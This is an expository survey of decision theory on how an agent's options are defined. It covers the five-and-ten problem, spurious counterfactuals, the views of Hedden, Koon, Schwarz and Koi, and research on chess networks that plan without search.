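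Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is protected in this way without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the one it is considering. If it proved that it would not take some action, the material conditional would make that action appear to lead to the best outcome, and the agent would take it. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no action on the list that the agent can prove it won't take.

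The protection disappears when the same procedure assesses a different program. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs "Low", where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never outputs "Med", and therefore also that "if the program outputs Med, the result is 3", so the procedure may identify Med as the program's best option. They ask whether it makes sense to say that such a program could have chosen High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would be an agent too. Their procedure has to be given a list of options, and it can be given one even for the rock.

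The chicken rule doesn't check the list either. If a designer added "levitate" to the two bills, the agent couldn't prove that it won't output "levitate". The word would be a possible output, even though the robot can't leave the ground.

For agents that use probabilities, the counterpart of the chicken rule is *epsilon-exploration*, which means taking every action with some small probability. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains the problem it addresses. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs trade on them. A trader can push down the estimated payoff of one action so that the agent avoids it. Since the agent never takes the action, nothing shows that the estimate was wrong, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round. With epsilon-exploration,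 the agent has evidence of what each action leads to.

Demski and Garrabrant think that this often works if the agent faces similar problems many times and can't predict when it is about to explore. But an action may have different consequences when it comes as a surprise. In their example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. She may overlook a tiny, random chance of theft, so the agent learns from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if it made stealing its normal behaviour, she would see this in the code and not hire it.

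### Ignorance or different code

Two further proposals address what it means for a program with known code to have alternatives. The difficulty is clearest when a robot takes the $5, later simulates its own code and finds that the code outputs 5. If the robot could have taken the $10, the same code could have output 10. But the code's output is a fixed calculation, so a world in which it output 10 would be logically incoherent. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term *logical counterfactuals* for attempts to reason about such worlds.

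*Counterfactual nonrealism* is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't know which bill it will take, so both are possible from its point of view, and it can work out what follows from taking each. Its options are therefore a kind of epistemic possibility, except that they depend on how much it has calculated so far, not on what an ideal reasoner could work out.

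This explains how a deterministic program can deliberate without believing anything false. But if the robot uses material conditionals to work out what follows, spurious proofs return and it needs the chicken rule again. The view also makes it hard to criticise a choice afterwards. Once an engineer has rerun the code, only one action remains possible for her, and "if the robot took the $10, it got nothing" is true. She can't use such conditionals to say that the robot should have taken the $10, although the robot could have used them just before it chose.

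Supporters of *policy-dependent source code* think the robot is considering the wrong world. The same code can't produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken the $10, its code would have been different, and it would have seen different code when it looked. This world is coherent. Its past differs from the actual past, as on Dorr's view of counterfactuals, because the programmers wrote a different program. A proof that the actual code outputs 5 doesn't make the alternative meaningless, because the alternative doesn't contain that code.

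The robot still has to decide what else would be different. Suppose it has chosen between two paths many times, and the left one has always paid $10 and the right one $5. It now considers a world in which its programmers built something that goes right despite this experience. That world might be a very odd one, in which the right path is likely to pay $100. If the robot bases its choice on that world, it will go right and collect $5. Its mistake is like that of the woman on the roof who thinks there would be a safety net if she jumped.

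Supporters reply that it would be even stranger for a program built to maximise its winnings to take the smaller sum while its code stayed the same. That seems correct, but it doesn't help the robot, which needs the right-hand path's payoff in the world it is in. The proposal is more useful to an engineer, who can write the other program and run it to find out what different code would have earned, as she does when she retrains a network and compares the results.

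### Leaving out what the agent thinks impossible

*Subjective naturalism* takes a different approach to actions that have probability zero. It treats a decision-maker as part of the physical world and sets two requirements for any theory of her choices. Under *richness*, the theory must include every proposition she can consider, even those about herself, such as "I will take the $10". Under *austerity*, the theory must not require her to evaluate anything she is certain can't happen.

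Savage's theory fails both requirements. It gives her no probabilities for her own acts and, as in the berry example, it makes her rank acts that she thinks impossible. Subjective naturalists prefer Jeffrey's approach, in which options are propositions, and they use the version that the mathematician Ethan Bolker put on an axiomatic footing in the 1960s. Every proposition except a contradiction has a probability above zero, and its desirability is

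Des(*A*) = *v*(*A*) / P(*A*)

Here *v*(*A*) is the sum of the value of each way *A* could come true times the probability of that way. If an agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it will take the $10, *v* is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the desirability is 6 / 0.6 = 10. The desirability of taking the $5 is (0.4 × 5) / 0.4 = 5. The formula never divides by zero.

But if the agent becomes certain that it will take the $5, austerity removes "I will take the $10" from the theory. This gets rid of the undefined value, but it leaves the agent with only one option and nothing to compare it with. Austerity also doesn't solve the cosmic ray problem. A one-in-a-million chance is above zero, so taking the $10 stays in the theory, and its desirability is still −10.

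Supporters of the approach offer it as a framework for describing beliefs and values, and it works with either an evidential or a causal rule for choosing. They don't claim that it solves all these problems. One of them thinks it needs an addition to represent how an agent comes to see something as under her control. Solving the five-and-ten problem would depend mostly on that addition, since the agent goes wrong by treating its own action as one more fact to predict.

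### Is the puzzle an artefact of "if"?

Some critics think we can learn about one logical device from five-and-ten, but little about choice. When people ask what would happen if they took the $10, they don't mean a material conditional. "If I jumped off this roof, I would float" doesn't become true just because I stay where I am. On this view, researchers used the logical "if" in place of the ordinary one so that their agents could use existing proof methods, and we should expect the substitute to fail sometimes. Almost any other design would take the $10. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly argues that we shouldn't infer how good an option is from the fact that we chose it.

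The critics are right about the spurious proof, which depends on the third row of the table of conditionals. But the logical inductor fails in a similar way even though it uses a market instead of a proof search, and the agent that uses conditional probabilities gets 0/0. All three methods have to evaluate an action that the agent never takes, and they have no reliable basis for doing so.

A reader in *Cross-posting some comments from the MIRI Blog* suggests fixing this by also considering a program with the two outputs swapped, and keeping only the payoffs that fit both programs. The original takes the $5 and gets $5, and the swapped program takes the $10 and gets $10, so only the correct pair of payoffs fits both. The reply is that the original agent looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't thought about spurious proofs, so researchers need general tools for avoiding such mistakes.

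The repair works because someone outside the problem can exchange one agent for another. Demski and Garrabrant make the same observation about decision problems in general. We can easily say what each action would lead to because we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes. They consider this division most of the task, and an agent inside the universe can't observe it. They accept that the agent may invent counterfactuals, but they think the puzzle remains because intelligent agents do somehow make decisions. They use the example of choosing the smaller bill because it is their simplest case of confusion about what actions lead to, and they don't predict that future machines will be stuck making that choice.

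They point out that people manage well even with strange counterfactuals. If you are sure you will take the $10 and someone asks what would happen if you took the $5, you might answer that you would have to be blind, but you still see that the $5 is worth less. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10, and that prediction can keep it from ever doing so.

A designer could give the agent a causal model in which its action is an input with two values, 5 and 10, and its winnings equal that input. The agent would then take the $10. The designer has specified both the options and the boundary between agent and world, which is reasonable for a machine that chooses between two bills. This approach is harder to defend when the world contains copies of the agent, because a model that changes one copy's action while leaving the other's fixed describes something that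 can't happen.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In some recent theories, predicting one's own actions is a normal part of learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans accordingly. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, whereas the paper's agents have beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. After every step, an agent updates its beliefs on both what it did and what it saw.

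Averaged by their weights, the universes provide two predictions, given the record *h* of everything so far:

- the self-model, ρ(*a* | *h*), which is the probability that the agent takes action *a*;
- the environment model, ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), which is the probability that it then observes *e*.

The ideal version of the agent ignores its self-model when choosing an action and looks for the policy that does best according to the environment model. It can therefore be nearly certain that it will take the $5 and still calculate what would happen if it took the $10. A simpler version uses the self-model to predict what it will do at later steps, but it still compares all the actions available now.

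The environment model is undefined for an action with probability zero, so Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent must give every possible record a nonzero probability. They note that including one completely random universe is enough. The values are then defined, but they may still not be sensible. For example, an agent might consider only two universes. In one, with weight 0.99, it always takes the $5 and gets $5. In the other, chance picks both the bill and the payoff, which is equally likely to be $0, $5 or $10. Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe, so the agent expects (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = $5 from doing so. It also expects $5 from taking the $5, so it has no reason to prefer the larger bill.

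A richer set would include universes in which the agent takes the $10 and receives $10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent gives the true universe some weight, its predictions become accurate as events unfold. But the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent that always takes the $5 could predict accurately without learning what it would receive for taking the $10.

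They also describe the choice without separating the environment from the agent. If every universe is deterministic, each one already fixes the agent's next action. To evaluate an action *a*, the agent sets aside the universes in which it does something else. It then picks the action whose remaining universes have the highest expected reward, as if it were choosing which universe to live in. The actions divide the universes much as *choice* divides histories in stit logic. In stit logic, however, every history is a way events could still go, while here at most one universe is real and the agent considers the others only because it can't yet rule them out.

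This affects what the agent expects from each option, as we can see when it plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs for the agent:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

An agent using causal decision theory assigns a fixed probability *p* to its copy cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2*p* and defection 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects. But identical deterministic programs make the same move, so the payoffs 0 and 3 can't occur. The kind of agent Meulemans and colleagues describe treats its own move as evidence about its copy's. It expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The two agents have the same options but differ in what they expect the copy to do under each.

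*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Wyeth and Hutter, studies a related agent called joint AIXI, which uses a single universal distribution to predict both its actions and its observations. Meulemans and colleagues explain that joint AIXI's own behaviour is too complex to be among the hypotheses it considers, so it fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations. They construct larger sets of universes that do contain the agents reasoning about them. Their construction addresses whether an agent can predict itself correctly, but not which actions it should consider.

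That list comes from the designer. Meulemans and colleagues specify a finite set of actions before they define a policy or a universe, and every universe assigns probabilities to members of that set. The agent can learn that an action is useless, or that it rarely takes it, but it can't discover an action missing from the set. Soares and Fallenstein mention a real case in which this would matter. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a search program meant to evolve an oscillating circuit had instead used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A list of the circuit's intended outputs would not have included receiving radio signals, so it would have been incomplete by Schwarz's condition Cover.

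## A hiker and a marksman: options as the agent sees them

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe receive a list of actions they can perform, whereas people are often unsure whether they can do something. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a creek. She can walk upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. She is also able to ford the creek, which would be best because it avoids a detour. But the water is fast and reaches halfway up her thighs, and she seriously doubts that she can get across.

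Hedden denies that Jane ought to ford the creek. He uses "ought" in a subjective sense, which depends on what an agent believes and not on how things are. If your friend has a headache and you give them pills you reasonably believe are painkillers, you do what you subjectively ought to do, even if the pills are rat poison. Hedden wants us to use this "ought" to guide our choices, to decide when to criticise people, and to predict what a rational person will do.

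Suppose that fording the creek is worth 10 to Jane, walking upstream 6 and turning back 0, and that it would be worth −100 if the current swept her away (all these numbers are invented). She thinks she has a 70% chance of getting across if she tries. "Jane fords the creek" is true only if she reaches the other side, so the probability that the current sweeps her away, given that she fords it, is zero. The proposition scores 10, and decision theory recommends it. But the value of trying to ford the creek is

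0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23

Jane should walk upstream. If we list "ford the creek" as one of her options, the calculation leaves out the possibility that worries her most, just as it left out the poison when we listed "I eat a blueberry".

### Three requirements and one answer

Hedden sets three requirements for anything that counts as an option:

- *Ability*: the agent is able to do it.
- *Belief*: the agent believes that she is able to do it.
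- *Dependence on mental states*: it is also an option for anyone else with the same beliefs and desires.

The ability requirement is needed because expected utility theory can assign a value to any proposition. "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" scores very highly, but nobody can now bring it about. Jane's doubts at the creek support the belief requirement. To argue that options depend on mental states, Hedden imagines Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane but can't ford her own creek. If their options differed, Jane ought to ford the creek and Twin Jane ought to turn back, although neither could tell which applied to her. If both turned back, we would have to criticise Jane and excuse her twin for making the same choice in the same state of mind.

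Three obvious definitions of an option each fail at least one requirement:

| An option is anything the agent … | Ability | Belief | Dependence on mental states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| can do | Met | Not met | Not met |
| believes she can do | Not met | Met | Met |
| knows she can do | Met | Met | Not met |

Knowledge fails because it depends on the world as well as the mind. If both women were confident, Jane would know that she could ford the creek, while Twin Jane would only believe it.

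Hedden answers that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek even if she might fail to get across, and the value of that decision is −23. Hedden argues that the decisions available to her depend only on her mind, using the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do something unless you believe you would fail to do it. He thinks other plausible views of decisions lead to the same conclusion.

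This answer also resolves a puzzle about a professor invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, accepting and not writing it would be worst, and the professor expects to procrastinate. If the options are "accept" and "decline", declining looks better. If we divide "accept" into "accept and write" and "accept and don't write", accepting and writing looks best. Together, the two lists imply that the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept. For Hedden, the only options are the decisions the professor can make now, and the best of these is the decision to decline. The professor may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for expecting to procrastinate without good evidence.

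### A demon, an angel and a bus

Something outside the agent might also prevent a decision. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a demon monitors your brain and will intervene if you are about to make a particular choice. Someone with no demon can have the same beliefs and desires as you and still be able to make a decision that you can't. Hedden first replied that the demands of rationality don't apply to anyone such a demon is monitoring.

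Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, shows that this reply excuses too much. In Koon's example, you have some savings and can decide to invest them, to buy lottery tickets or to jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel will redirect your thoughts if you are about to choose the woodchipper, but she doesn't care about your finances. You buy the lottery tickets, so the angel does nothing. It still seems that you should have invested the money.

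Hedden later limited the excuse to cases where the demon blocks the option that looks best to the agent. Koon replaces the angel with an imp who blocks only the decision to invest. If you then choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets, you are surely being irrational, but on Hedden's revised view there is nothing you ought to have done. Koon thinks you ought to choose the best of the decisions you can still make. This also has an awkward result, because if you buy the tickets without knowing about the imp, you escape criticism even though you passed up what you thought was a better option.

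Koon then argues that ability and dependence on mental states can't both be requirements. The argument allows an agent's options to depend on her whole internal mental state, and not just her beliefs and desires. It has four premises and two conclusions:

1. For any agent at any time, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who ceases to exist immediately afterwards.
2. Such a duplicate can't exercise any of the options she seems to have at that time.
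3. A duplicate who can't exercise any of her apparent options has no options. This follows from the ability requirement.
4. So for any agent at any time, there could be a duplicate with no options.
5. If an agent could have a duplicate with no options, the agent has none either. This follows from dependence on mental states.
6. So no agent ever has any options.

A bus might hit the duplicate a microsecond from now. Premise 2 holds because even a decision takes time. (Koon sets aside time travellers and godlike beings.) Hedden has said elsewhere that an ideally rational agent would need no time to decide and that people are therefore imperfectly rational. Koon points out that this doesn't help, because the argument concludes that people have no options, not that they choose badly. Since that conclusion is absurd and the ability requirement seems indispensable, Koon rejects the claim that options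 depend on mental states.

The bus has the same effect as the meteor in Garrabrant's frame, which took away all the agent's control until we deleted its column. We could likewise ask what Jane can decide, assuming nothing interrupts her. Jane and Twin Jane would then have the same options again, which is most of what Hedden wanted. But whether that assumption is true depends on the traffic, not on Jane's mind, so Koon is right that mental states alone don't determine what she can do.

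Schwarz makes an assumption of this sort when he restricts decision theory to agents who can make every decision on their lists. This excludes some puzzling cases. Suppose you have good reason to turn left at a junction, but a demon will strike you down as soon as he detects that you are about to decide to turn left. The only decision you can make is to turn right. But if you are rational, we should predict that the demon will strike you down rather than that you will turn right, so it seems that "left" belongs on your list even though you can't choose it.

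He admits that this may also exclude agents who merely suspect that there is a demon. If you decide to turn left, no demon has stopped you, so the probability that he strikes you down given that decision is zero, and the calculation leaves out the danger. Hedden moved from actions to decisions so that Jane's calculation would include the risk of failing to get across, but evaluating decisions leaves out the risk of failing to decide in the same way.

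### What you can make true at will

In 1981 David Lewis proposed a definition based on what an agent "can act at will so as to make" true. On his definition, an agent's options are a set of propositions that meets three conditions:

- exactly one of them is true in each possible world under consideration;
- she can make any of them true at will;
- she can't make true at will any proposition that is more specific than one of them.

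Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that you can always make something more specific true. Let *P* be "I raise my hand" and *Q* be "Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon". Since *Q* is true, raising your hand makes "*P* and *Q*" true. This conjunction is more specific than *P*, so *P* isn't an option. By the same reasoning, every option would have to include Caesar's crossing, so no option would be true in the worlds where he didn't cross. The options would no longer cover all the possibilities, so nothing meets the definition.

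This matters when the agent doesn't know the fact in question. In a quiz where raising your hand is a bet that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, you couldn't lose the bet if you chose an option that included the crossing.

The next example is from Schwarz's *What are our options? (again)*. Bob is looking at a button. It is a light switch, but he isn't sure of this.

| | The button is a light switch | The button is something else |
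| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob presses it | *A*₁ | *A*₂ |
| Bob doesn't press it | *A*₃ | *A*₄ |

Bob's options should be the two rows. He can make *A*₁ true, but if *A*₁ and *A*₃ were options, other options would have to cover *A*₂ and *A*₄, and he can't make those true because he can't turn a light switch into something else. For the same reason, Schwarz thinks Hedden was wrong to say that Lewis counts fording the creek as an option for Jane. Another option would have to cover the worlds in which she is too weak to cross, and she can't make herself too weak. The problem with Lewis's definition is that it often leaves an agent with no options.

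Schwarz had tried to repair the definition by excluding facts that the agent is unsure of and can't control. This removes *A*₁, since *A*₁ settles what the button is. But it doesn't seem to remove "Bob presses the button if and only if it is a light switch", which is true in *A*₁ and *A*₄. Bob makes this true by pressing the button, and it doesn't settle what the button is. Suppose he wins a prize for pressing light switches and leaving other buttons alone. The proposition guarantees him the prize, so decision theory would recommend it, but he wouldn't know whether to press. The robot without a camera has the same difficulty with "take the umbrella if and only if it rains". One of its two rows will match the weather, but the robot doesn't know which, so it can't deliberately choose the matching one.

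### Thousands of ways to aim

Ability requires that an available decision could make each option true, and Cover requires that the options cover everything the agent can do. Schwarz adds two more conditions in a 2020 paper in *Mind*. One of them, *Maximality*, requires that no option entail another, so if you can raise your left hand or your right hand, "raise a hand" isn't a further option.

Maximality can also exclude options whose expected utility is misleading. Suppose someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you should keep them open. But "I close my eyes" has a high expected utility, because if your eyes did close, it would probably be by accident. Maximality excludes this proposition if the list also contains "I intentionally close my eyes", which is more specific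 and entails it.

The other condition, which Schwarz calls Deliberational Certainty, is that you must be able to become rationally certain that an option is true just by deciding on it. Suppose one of the two berries in front of you is poisonous, and you don't know which. You may be certain that you can eat the harmless one, since you can eat either. But deciding to eat it wouldn't make you certain that you will, so "eat the harmless berry" isn't an option. The condition also excludes Bob's plan to press the button if and only if it is a light switch.

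An example from Jeffrey's work in the 1960s shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions together. An experienced marksman aiming at a distant target adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. His control is so fine that he is in effect choosing among thousands of combinations of turning forces in his joints. Cover requires a different option for each combination. Certainty through deliberation requires that, just by deciding, he could become sure of a description that distinguishes his choice from all the others.

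"I shoot at the target" is too vague, because it fits thousands of the combinations. "I hold the rifle at exactly these three angles" is precise enough, but the marksman doesn't know the angles and can't become certain of them by deciding to shoot.

One could reply that the marksman chooses only to shoot at the target, and that some automatic process in his body does the rest. Schwarz rejects this because the way the marksman aims has a rational explanation. The marksman holds the rifle as he does because of what he wants and what he knows about the wind, even if he never consciously thinks about the angles.

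Hedden's decisions don't solve the problem. If the marksman's option is "I decide to shoot at the target", it doesn't distinguish one way of aiming from another. If it is "I decide to set my joints to combination *V*", he has no idea that he is deciding this. Schwarz imagines that somebody offers him a prize for making exactly that decision. If it were one of his options, and he knew that making it would win the prize, he would be irrational not to win. But he can't tell which of his decisions it is.

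Even simple actions fail a strict test of certainty. You can't be completely sure that your arms will go up when you decide to raise them, since your muscles might have just stopped working. And if "I raise my arms" were an option, it would score well merely because it rules out paralysis, even though wanting not to be paralysed gives you no reason to raise your arms.

Koon drops the requirement that agents always know their options, and builds options from *atomic movements*. Each is a precise way of using one muscle, or one mental faculty, over a short period. An option specifies a movement for everything the agent consciously controls. If you can't choose between moving your hand six micrometres and moving it seven, these count as the same movement. A marksman with 20 muscles and three ways of using each would have 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion, and Koon suspects that any sufficiently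 detailed theory will produce a similarly huge number of options. The theory handles Cover well, but Schwarz's prize seems to be a problem for it too, since the marksman can't tell which combination of movements is *V*.

### A robot that moves left, probably

Jeffrey's solution was to treat an option as a set of probabilities over the different things that might happen, rather than as a single proposition that the agent makes true. He had already argued that people often learn without becoming certain of anything. For example, a glance at the sky might raise your confidence that it is cloudy to 95%. He suggested that choosing works the same way.

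Schwarz tests this on a robot whose planning software can send its motors a command, *L*, which normally moves it to the left. A glass wall may be in the way, or the floor may be slippery, in which case the command works only half the time. The probability that the robot moves left is then

P(no wall and dry floor) + 0.5 × P(no wall and slippery floor)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a wall and is sure that the floor is dry. Its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2. It then learns that someone has mopped, and its probability for a slippery floor rises to 0.75, whether or not there is a wall. The new probability of moving left is

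0.8 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

The robot has lost the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and gained the option of moving left with probability 0.5, though its motors haven't changed. Schwarz asks how the planning software is supposed to work out that sending *L* now gives it the second option. A programmer could build in the formula above, but then the robot couldn't learn that the formula was wrong if, for instance, a thick carpet also stopped its wheels.

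Schwarz's own proposal starts from *control states*, the internal states through which an agent's beliefs and desires produce behaviour. The robot's motor commands are control states, and so are people's decisions, conscious or not. Each control state *X* gets a primitive label, *X*\*, and these labels are the agent's options. When the robot chooses *L*\*, it becomes certain of *L*\*, and a reliable mechanism sends the command *L*. The label doesn't describe the command or where the robot will go, so the robot has to learn where it will go by choosing *L*\* and observing what happens.

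Suppose the robot's charger is on the left and reaching it is worth 10, while staying in place is worth 0. A second command, *C*, calls an engineer. This command is certain to work and is worth 6.

| Option | Dry floor | Floor may be slippery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *L*\* | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| *C*\* | 6 | 6 |

The robot should choose *L*\* at first and *C*\* after the mopping. Its options stay the same, and only its beliefs about their consequences change. The robot still has Jeffrey's probabilities, but it now calculates them from its beliefs about *L*\*.

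The labels meet the conditions that ordinary descriptions couldn't. No label entails another, so the list satisfies Maximality. It satisfies Cover because every control state has a label. The robot can be certain of *L*\* without being certain of anything about the wall or the floor. Ability holds too, as long as we leave out the demons. The marksman has thousands of labels, and through practice he has learned how his shots tend to go under each. If somebody offers him a prize for combination *V*, one of his labels would win it, but he isn't irrational if he misses the prize, because he gives each label only a small chance of winning.

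Schwarz is willing to give up the word "proposition" if it seems like cheating to satisfy the conditions with propositions that don't describe the world. He needs only something the agent can attach probabilities to, and he notes that AI researchers already represent a robot's options in roughly this way. He also thinks we can keep using ordinary descriptions in most cases. "Eat a berry" is good enough as long as the exact way of picking it makes little difference and the chance of sudden paralysis wouldn't change the answer.

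### How options come to mind

The marksman can have thousands of options in Schwarz's sense without thinking of any of them. But someone deciding where to take her partner for dinner usually has a short list in mind. *Options as mentalia*, a talk listed under Polaris Koi's name in the ESPP (2026) conference programme, treats options as the agent's own mental representations. On this view, a course of behaviour counts as an option only if the agent represents it as something for her to do and takes it to be feasible.

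Koi's account explains why the list is short. A town may have hundreds of restaurants, but the person choosing doesn't know all of them and can hold only so many in mind. Koi points out that a painter deciding what to paint may imagine something that doesn't exist yet. Her options therefore can't be described as everything available minus what she hasn't heard of, as the restaurant-goer's might be.

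On this account, an option might be missing for either of two reasons. A student may never have imagined becoming a doctor because she knows too little about the profession. Another may imagine it clearly but believe that people like her can't do it. More information might be enough to give the first student the option, but the second would have to change her view of herself.

*Inverse option generation* cites earlier research in which people trying to think of solutions to a problem most often came up with ones they considered both common and valuable. People therefore seem to do some evaluating before they compare the options they have thought of. This may be why the chess player who wrote to McAllester usually considered only two or three moves.

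Koi describes how people form their lists of options, whereas Hedden and Schwarz ask which list a theory of rational choice should use. The two lists can differ. If the diner wrongly believes that a restaurant is open, going there is an option in Koi's sense, but it fails Ability. If she forgets the best restaurant in town, her list fails Cover. When we tell her that she could have gone there, we are using a longer list than hers.

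Schwarz's account doesn't have to explain how options come to mind, because it starts with all the control states. He says a complete model of an agent must specify them, and for a robot this is the designer's job. If the motors accept a command to turn on the spot and the designer forgets to label it, the list fails Cover. But if the motors could turn the robot on the spot and no command makes them do it, the robot can't turn in Schwarz's sense, so the list can omit turning and still satisfy Cover. An engineer who complains that such a robot should have turned is criticising its design.

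The designer also has to decide which internal states to label. People seem to have a hierarchy of control systems between a decision and a movement, and Schwarz simplifies by treating this hierarchy as machinery for selecting the final motor command. A robot might have one program that chooses "go left" and another that turns this into a speed for each wheel. The robot may have only a handful of options if the designer labels the first program's outputs, but thousands if she labels the wheel speeds.

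## Chess and Sokoban networks: whether a learned policy compares alternatives

A chess network is easier to design than Schwarz's robot, because the rules of chess supply a finite list of moves and the network can have one output for each. But a network can have an output for every move without working out what any of them would lead to. Conventional chess programs work this out by searching. Some trained networks play very strongly without a separate search procedure, and researchers have looked inside them to find out whether they do anything similar internally.

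### Tree search and a single pass

Suppose White has three legal moves and Black has two replies to each. A program that uses tree search generates the six resulting positions and estimates White's chance of winning from each.

| White's move | Black's first reply | Black's second reply | Worse of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight move | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Pawn advance | 80% | 30% | 30% |
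| Bishop move | 50% | 45% | 45% |

The program assumes Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so it plays the knight move. It also considered the pawn advance, in the plain sense that its memory held the position after Black's second reply and the 30% that counted against the advance. Real programs look much further ahead and skip most branches. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, for example, use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores lines that a neural network rates as promising.

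A policy network takes the position as its input and processes it once, layer by layer. It then outputs a number, called a logit, for each entry in a fixed list of moves. The list has to cover every position, so most of its entries are illegal in any particular one. A separate routine applies the rules of chess and sets the illegal logits to minus infinity, which is called masking. The last step turns each remaining logit *z* into a probability:

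P(*a*) = exp(*z*ₐ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵦ)

The sum runs over every move *b* on the list. Here are the three legal moves again, with one illegal move added to show what the mask does.

| Move | Logit | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Castling (illegal here) | 3 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Knight move | 2 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Pawn advance | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Bishop move | 0 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

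The network also prefers the knight move. But the pawn advance's 0.24 isn't a chance of winning, and the calculation doesn't have to represent Black's replies. The formula compares the four logits, but it would do the same if they came from a table of memorised positions.

### Three networks and one teacher

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared networks that differ in how they use alternatives. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong program that searches, evaluate the positions. This gave them about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a legal move. They then trained three kinds of network with similar designs:

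- An *action-value* network receives a position and one move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. A program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest value.
- A *state-value* network receives only a position and predicts the chance of winning from it. A program works out the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off.
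- An *imitation* network receives a position and gives probabilities to 1,968 possible moves. Its training examples contain only the move that Stockfish liked best.

The first two policies compare alternatives by design, because a loop outside the network goes through all the legal moves, typically about 30. The imitation network runs once. None of the three explicitly examines what happens after the opponent's reply.

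The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

Ruoss and colleagues used smaller networks to compare the three kinds. The table gives their ratings relative to the imitation network, first when all three learned from the same games and then when they had the same number of training examples. A gap of 250 points means the stronger player should score about 80%.

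| Network | Puzzles solved, same games | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action-value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Imitation | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network outperformed the state-value network because it had more training examples, one for each legal move in every position. When each was trained on 40 million examples, the two performed equally well, while the imitation network was still about 250 points behind.

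The 250-point gap may not be entirely due to comparing moves during play, because the imitation network also had poorer information. Its examples didn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that most of the gap would close if the network learned from Stockfish's preferences over all the moves, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a network may need information about alternatives during training more than it needs to compare them during play.

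Their tournament gives better evidence that comparison during play helps. They entered the same Leela network, with identical weights, using three ways of choosing moves. It was rated 2292 when it played the move its policy output favoured, 2418 when a program used its value output to compare all the legal moves, and 2858 when it guided a tree search. The differences in rating therefore came from how the surrounding program used the network.

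A policy can also compare every move without having a plan. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so the action-value network couldn't distinguish quick mates from slow ones. In one game it chose a mate in five over a mate in three. The network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may pursue a different mate each turn and never complete one. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose when the top five moves all looked completely winning.

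Without the mask, the imitation network still chose a legal move in at least 99.5% of positions, but the action-value network did so in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. Its training had never included an illegal move, so its values for those moves were meaningless. This network can rank the options, but it needs the mask to supply a list that satisfies Schwarz's Ability condition.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another network that plays without search, designed to play strongly rather than to copy a search program. In one position, the network pushes a pawn to trap a white rook. If a certain white pawn is missing, the trap wouldn't work, and the network doesn't choose that move. This behaviour is consistent with foresight, but also with having learned to recognise trapped rooks without representing any future move. Researchers need to examine the network's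 internal calculations to tell which explanation is right.

### The third move in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network with the search switched off. In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting both sides. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it calculates the logit for the knight move.

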